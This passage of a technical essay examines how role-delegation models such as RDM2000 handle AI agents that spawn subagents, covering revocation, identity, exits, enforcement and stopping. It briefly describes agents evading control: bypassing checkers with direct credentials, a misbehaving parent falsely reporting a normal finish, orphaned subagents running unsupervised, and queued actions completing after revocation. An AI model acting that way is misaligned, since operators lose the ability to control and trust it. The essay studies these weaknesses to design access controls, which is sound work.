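| O makes a weak grant-independent revocation of A1 | O, A, B, A2 | A1 has lost the role |
| O makes a weak noncascading revocation of A | O, B, A1, A2 | O, as the new delegator |
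| O makes a weak cascading revocation of A | O, B | A1 has lost the role |
| A's delegation expires without cascading | O, B, A1, A2 | Unclear, because RDM2000 names no successor |
| A's delegation expires with cascading | O, B | A1 has lost the role |

Under the grant-dependent default, only A could revoke A1 directly, and A has exited. O can still remove A1 and keep A2 by making two requests. It first revokes A without cascading, which makes O the delegator of A1 and A2, and then revokes A1. This works only while A's membership is still in the records, so if the system deleted that membership as soon as A exited, O would have no way to remove just one of the two. It would be better for the system to treat the exit as a noncascading revocation by O, which would make O their delegator in the same step.

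Weak and strong revocation have the same results in this example because every agent belongs only to the analyst role. If an agent outside A1's delegation path later delegated a senior role to A1, then A1 would, like Mark, have two delegators, and O could not remove A1 from both roles.

Cascading expiry would remove A1 and A2 at 10:00, 70 minutes before their own delegations end, even though A finished its work normally. Some systems use a stricter link, where a credential works only while a controlling program keeps sending a signal called a heartbeat. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) mentions such credentials as a way to limit how long authority lasts after its controller is lost. If A had to send the heartbeat, A1 and A2 would lose access soon after 9:30. That would be useful if A had crashed, but here it would interrupt work A had left them to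 complete.

### A new agent belongs to no role

RBDM0 does not allow the first delegation in the example. It forbids delegation between members of the same role and requires the recipient to be an original member of another role. If the system treats A as a copy of O, A is already an analyst, so O may not delegate the role to it. If the system treats A as a new user, A has no role yet, so no pair in can-delegate applies to it.

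A company could create a role called helper, assign every new agent to it, and allow analysts to delegate to helpers. O could then delegate to A and B, but A still could not delegate to A1 and A2 because RBDM0 allows only one step. The company would also have to make an administrative assignment before every delegation. Barka and Sandhu wanted to avoid that work, but it matters less if a program does it.

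RDM2000 is more flexible because it allows the prerequisite condition to be empty. A rule such as (analyst, ∅, 2) would let an analyst delegate the role to any other user, to a depth of two. A new agent would qualify, but so would every other agent in the system, including one that belongs to a supplier. A safer condition would be membership of a basic role that the launching service gives only to agents it has started. ARBAC97 also allows a condition that is always true, which every agent would likewise meet.

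### Each copy needs its own identity

The role models identify a member by user and role. If A1 and A2 run under one account, they share one membership, so nobody can revoke them separately. RDM2000 would also disallow A's second delegation, because the account would already be a member of the analyst role.

A program alone cannot identify an agent. Zhu and Wang, in their paper on agent populations, point out that the same files can run twice, come back after a revocation, or start under two different authorities. They identify each agent by its program, configuration, parent and a new sequence number. A restored old version of an agent therefore counts as a new agent and needs new authorization. In RDM2000, by contrast, a second delegation to the same user can make an old delegation path valid again.

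The prototype does not check who is making a request or implement digital signatures, so its tests show how the rules behave when identities are correct, not whether one agent can impersonate another. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who is acting for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority each agent receives. RDM2000 handles delegation and assumes that another system has handled identity binding.

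### The delegator may be gone for good

An officer on leave can come back and make a grant-dependent revocation, but A has exited for good.

Restarting A would help only if the new process kept A's identity. If every restarted agent gets a new identity, as Zhu and Wang recommend, the system would not recognise the new process as A1's delegator. Grant-dependent revocation therefore suits long-running agents but not parents that exist for a single task.

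Letting earlier agents in the path revoke solves the problem for A1 as long as O is running. If O also exits, no earlier agent is left to revoke. The original member should therefore be a person or a permanent supervising service, or a security officer should have authority over the whole tree.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same danger, in which someone terminates a supervisor agent and its subagents keep running without oversight. It recommends that interrupting a parent should also interrupt its subagents. In role terms, this is a cascading revocation that starts when a process stops. It would be the wrong response to A's exit, because A had finished its work.

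The system could ask each parent to report when it has finished, and treat any other exit as an interruption. After a normal finish, O would take over A1 and A2. After a crash or a forced stop, the system would revoke them. A parent that misused its role could also report a normal finish, so the system should use the report only to decide what happens to useful work, not to judge whether the subagents are trustworthy. RDM2000 would need an extra rule for this. Its rule for grant-dependent revocation requires the revoker and the revoked member to be different users, so A cannot give up its own role when it exits.

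### Every use has to reach the checker

Lazy enforcement does not affect sessions that are already open, which matters more for agents because they may run for days. An agent may also keep a credential that a service accepts without checking the delegation records. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is offline when someone revokes its ancestor. One of the offline agent's subagents may later present a saved permission that still looks valid.

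Their protocol deals with this by checking the agent's ancestors at every protected action, not just when the agent starts. An agent that was offline during the revocation fails the check at its next attempt. *DelegateGuard* (2026), another design for agents, sends tool calls, memory writes, delegation requests and messages between agents through one monitor, which can refuse them. Both designs work only if agents cannot bypass the checker. If A1 has a database password and can connect directly, neither design can stop it from using the database.

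Recording a chain does not guarantee that a restriction reaches everyone in it. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) makes this point about existing agent systems and recommends examining the rules each system applies. It also raises the possibility of restricting agents further down a chain before revoking their credentials. RDM2000 has no such intermediate state. If O suspects A of misconduct while A is still working, O can only revoke the role or leave it in place.

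### An agent may have several parents

B may also need A1's help. RDM2000 allows only one delegator for each membership, so a cascading revocation of A would also revoke A1, and B would lose A1's help.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a different rule for agents. They record delegations as a graph, in which an agent can have several parents, and let it keep its authority as long as at least one valid path from an original source remains. If someone withdraws a delegation e from graph G, the agents that lose authority are:

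`reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})`

Here `reach(G)` is the set of agents that have a path from an original source, and the backslash means set difference. If both A and B have delegated to A1, withdrawing O's delegation to A removes A and A2, but A1 stays because it still has a path through B.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 of the 25 included an agent with more than one parent. Across the runs, their rule preserved 320 shared agents that a cascade through a tree would have removed. Repeating the runs adds no new workflows, so 13 in 25 is weak evidence of how common sharing is in deployed systems. It does show that ordinary workflows can break RDM2000's assumption of one delegator.

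Under the new rule, if A and B withdraw their delegations to A1 at the same time, a system that considers each withdrawal separately will find another path each time and let A1 keep the role. The system has to remove both delegations from the graph before checking for remaining paths.

In 8 of the 25 combinations, agents under different organisations' control shared a subagent. A cascade that covers only one organisation's records can then miss agents further down the chain. Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to DW-RBAC, another role-based model, because it relies on a central engine in a single domain. RDM2000's police prototype also keeps all its delegations in one database, so it would miss an agent that A had started on another company's system unless that company reported it.

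A second path is a good reason to keep A1 if A has finished, but a poor one if A was compromised, because A1 may still be following A's instructions even though its authority now comes from B. The 2026 paper on revocation by Zhu and Wang requires a shared agent to switch explicitly to authority that does not depend on the revoked source. The switch establishes which permission the agent is using, but someone still has to check what A told it to do.

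### More members can do more

Barka and Sandhu regard delegation within a role as meaningless because the recipient already has the role's permissions. Copying an agent is different because two copies can use the same permissions at the same time.

A police department can delegate only to the officers it has, but an agent may be able to create as many recipients as its budget allows. If each analyst may export 100 customer records a day, O and its four subagents could export 500 between them. If every agent delegated to five others, to a depth of three, the tree would contain 156 members including O and could export 15,600 records a day.

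RDM2000 can reduce the problem by limiting the number of members in a role, which is one of the constraints Zhang and colleagues list. The limit would stop O's tree from growing, but it would not make the agents share one allowance. In the session version they could easily share one, because the system would count exports by user.

In Zhu and Wang's example, an agent can spend 100 units, and copying its permission to two successors would let them spend 200 in total. Their protocol instead divides the unspent amount between the successors and retires the original agent in the same step. This fits A well. If A had exported 40 records before it finished, A1 and A2 would divide the remaining 60, and A would not leave an unused membership behind. The protocol does not fit O, because O keeps working while A and B do.

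### What the role models get right

Despite these gaps, RDM2000 already has much of what a system for managing subagents needs. It records who delegated to whom, limits the length of a chain, lets an ancestor remove a whole branch, and provides a way to reattach agents whose parent has left. *DelegateGuard* stores similar information in a table, where each entry includes the agent that has the permission, the parent entry, the number of further steps allowed and whether it has been revoked. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also lists depth-limited and time-limited delegation among the kinds that agents need.

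RDM2000 is more flexible than DelegateGuard when a parent leaves. Revoking an entry in DelegateGuard revokes everything below it, whereas RDM2000 can remove A and keep A1 and A2. Zhu and Wang's population protocol also lets a subagent continue after its ancestor is revoked, but only with a new grant from a source that does not depend on the revoked line. That requirement is sensible after misconduct, but when a parent has merely finished, reattaching its subagents to O is simpler and keeps the record of where their authority came from.

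Some researchers doubt that roles suit agents at all. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) objects that RBAC does not support onward delegation by itself. That is true of RBAC96, but RDM2000 was an attempt to add onward delegation. The paper also objects that RBAC cannot express rules such as allowing an agent to use a dataset only when acting for a particular person within a particular workflow. RDM2000 does not remove this limit, because it still delegates whole roles.

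*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a support assistant whose permissions should depend on the customer, the state of the support ticket and how sensitive the information is. A company that created a separate role for every combination would soon have too many to manage. It would probably do better to use the delegation tree to decide whether A1 still has any authority, and a second check to decide whether a particular request is acceptable.

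None of these proposals appears to apply ARBAC97, RBDM0 or RDM2000 directly to AI agents. Zhu and Wang's revocation paper cites earlier rule-based accounts of delegation and a classification of revocations, but builds its own model. In the older literature on role delegation, "agent-based delegation" means that a third party arranges a delegation for an absent colleague, as when a hospital secretary gives a physician's key to a resident, so it is not a precedent for software that starts copies of itself.

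### Removing authority and stopping activity

Revoking A1's role changes what A1 may do but does not stop A1 from running. A1 can keep processing the records it has already read and pass them to A2. It may have another credential, such as a shared key, that still works. It may also have started a job on another system that will finish without it.

The same things can happen with people. An officer who loses a delegated role can still remember a file, keep a printed copy, use a password from a colleague, or have sent an order that someone else is about to carry out. Agents make the problem worse because they can copy thousands of records exactly and send them on in seconds. But an operator who controls the computer can stop an agent and delete its memory, which no employer can do to an officer.

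The operator therefore needs to both revoke A1's role and stop A1. Stopping A1 without revoking its role leaves a membership that another program could use if it obtained A1's credentials. Revoking first is usually safer, because some systems automatically restart a program that stops, and the restarted agent should then come back without the role. Even after both steps, a parent that is still running can start a replacement and delegate the role to it, so if the parent is also under suspicion, the operator should begin with the parent.

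Zhu and Wang show how an action can still happen after an operator appears to have stopped everything. For example, an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit, but a shared worker can still take the message and turn the reservation into a completed action.

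Their protocol for ending an authority has four parts:

1. Retire the current version of the authority, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Block the old version at every service that could still carry out an action.
3. Account for each message and action that a service accepted before its block took effect.
4. Let shared work continue only if it switches to another authority that is sufficient on its own.

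Revocation in RDM2000 roughly corresponds to the first part, because it deletes memberships and so prevents new activations and delegations. It has no equivalent of the second and third parts, which deal with work that has already left the agent.

The protocol reports that the authority has stopped, that it has not stopped, or that the result is unknown. The last answer is unavoidable if an outside service cannot block old requests or show which ones are pending. Such a service may look the same from outside whether it has no pending work or a delayed request from A1. If it does, a checker must give the same answer in both cases, and either "stopped" or "not stopped" would be wrong in one of them.

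Zhu and Wang tested their implementation in 17 scenarios, all with the expected results. The system accepted a late action in the two scenarios that relied on cancellation alone and in one that only retired the authority. It rejected the action in two scenarios that also blocked the old authority at the service, and in two more that tested a restart and an outdated process. The tests used no real outside services, so they support the design but do not show how often late actions occur in commercial systems.

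Even a complete stop does not undo earlier actions. If A1 emailed customer records to an outside address at 9:39 and O revoked A1 at 9:40, the recipient still has the records.
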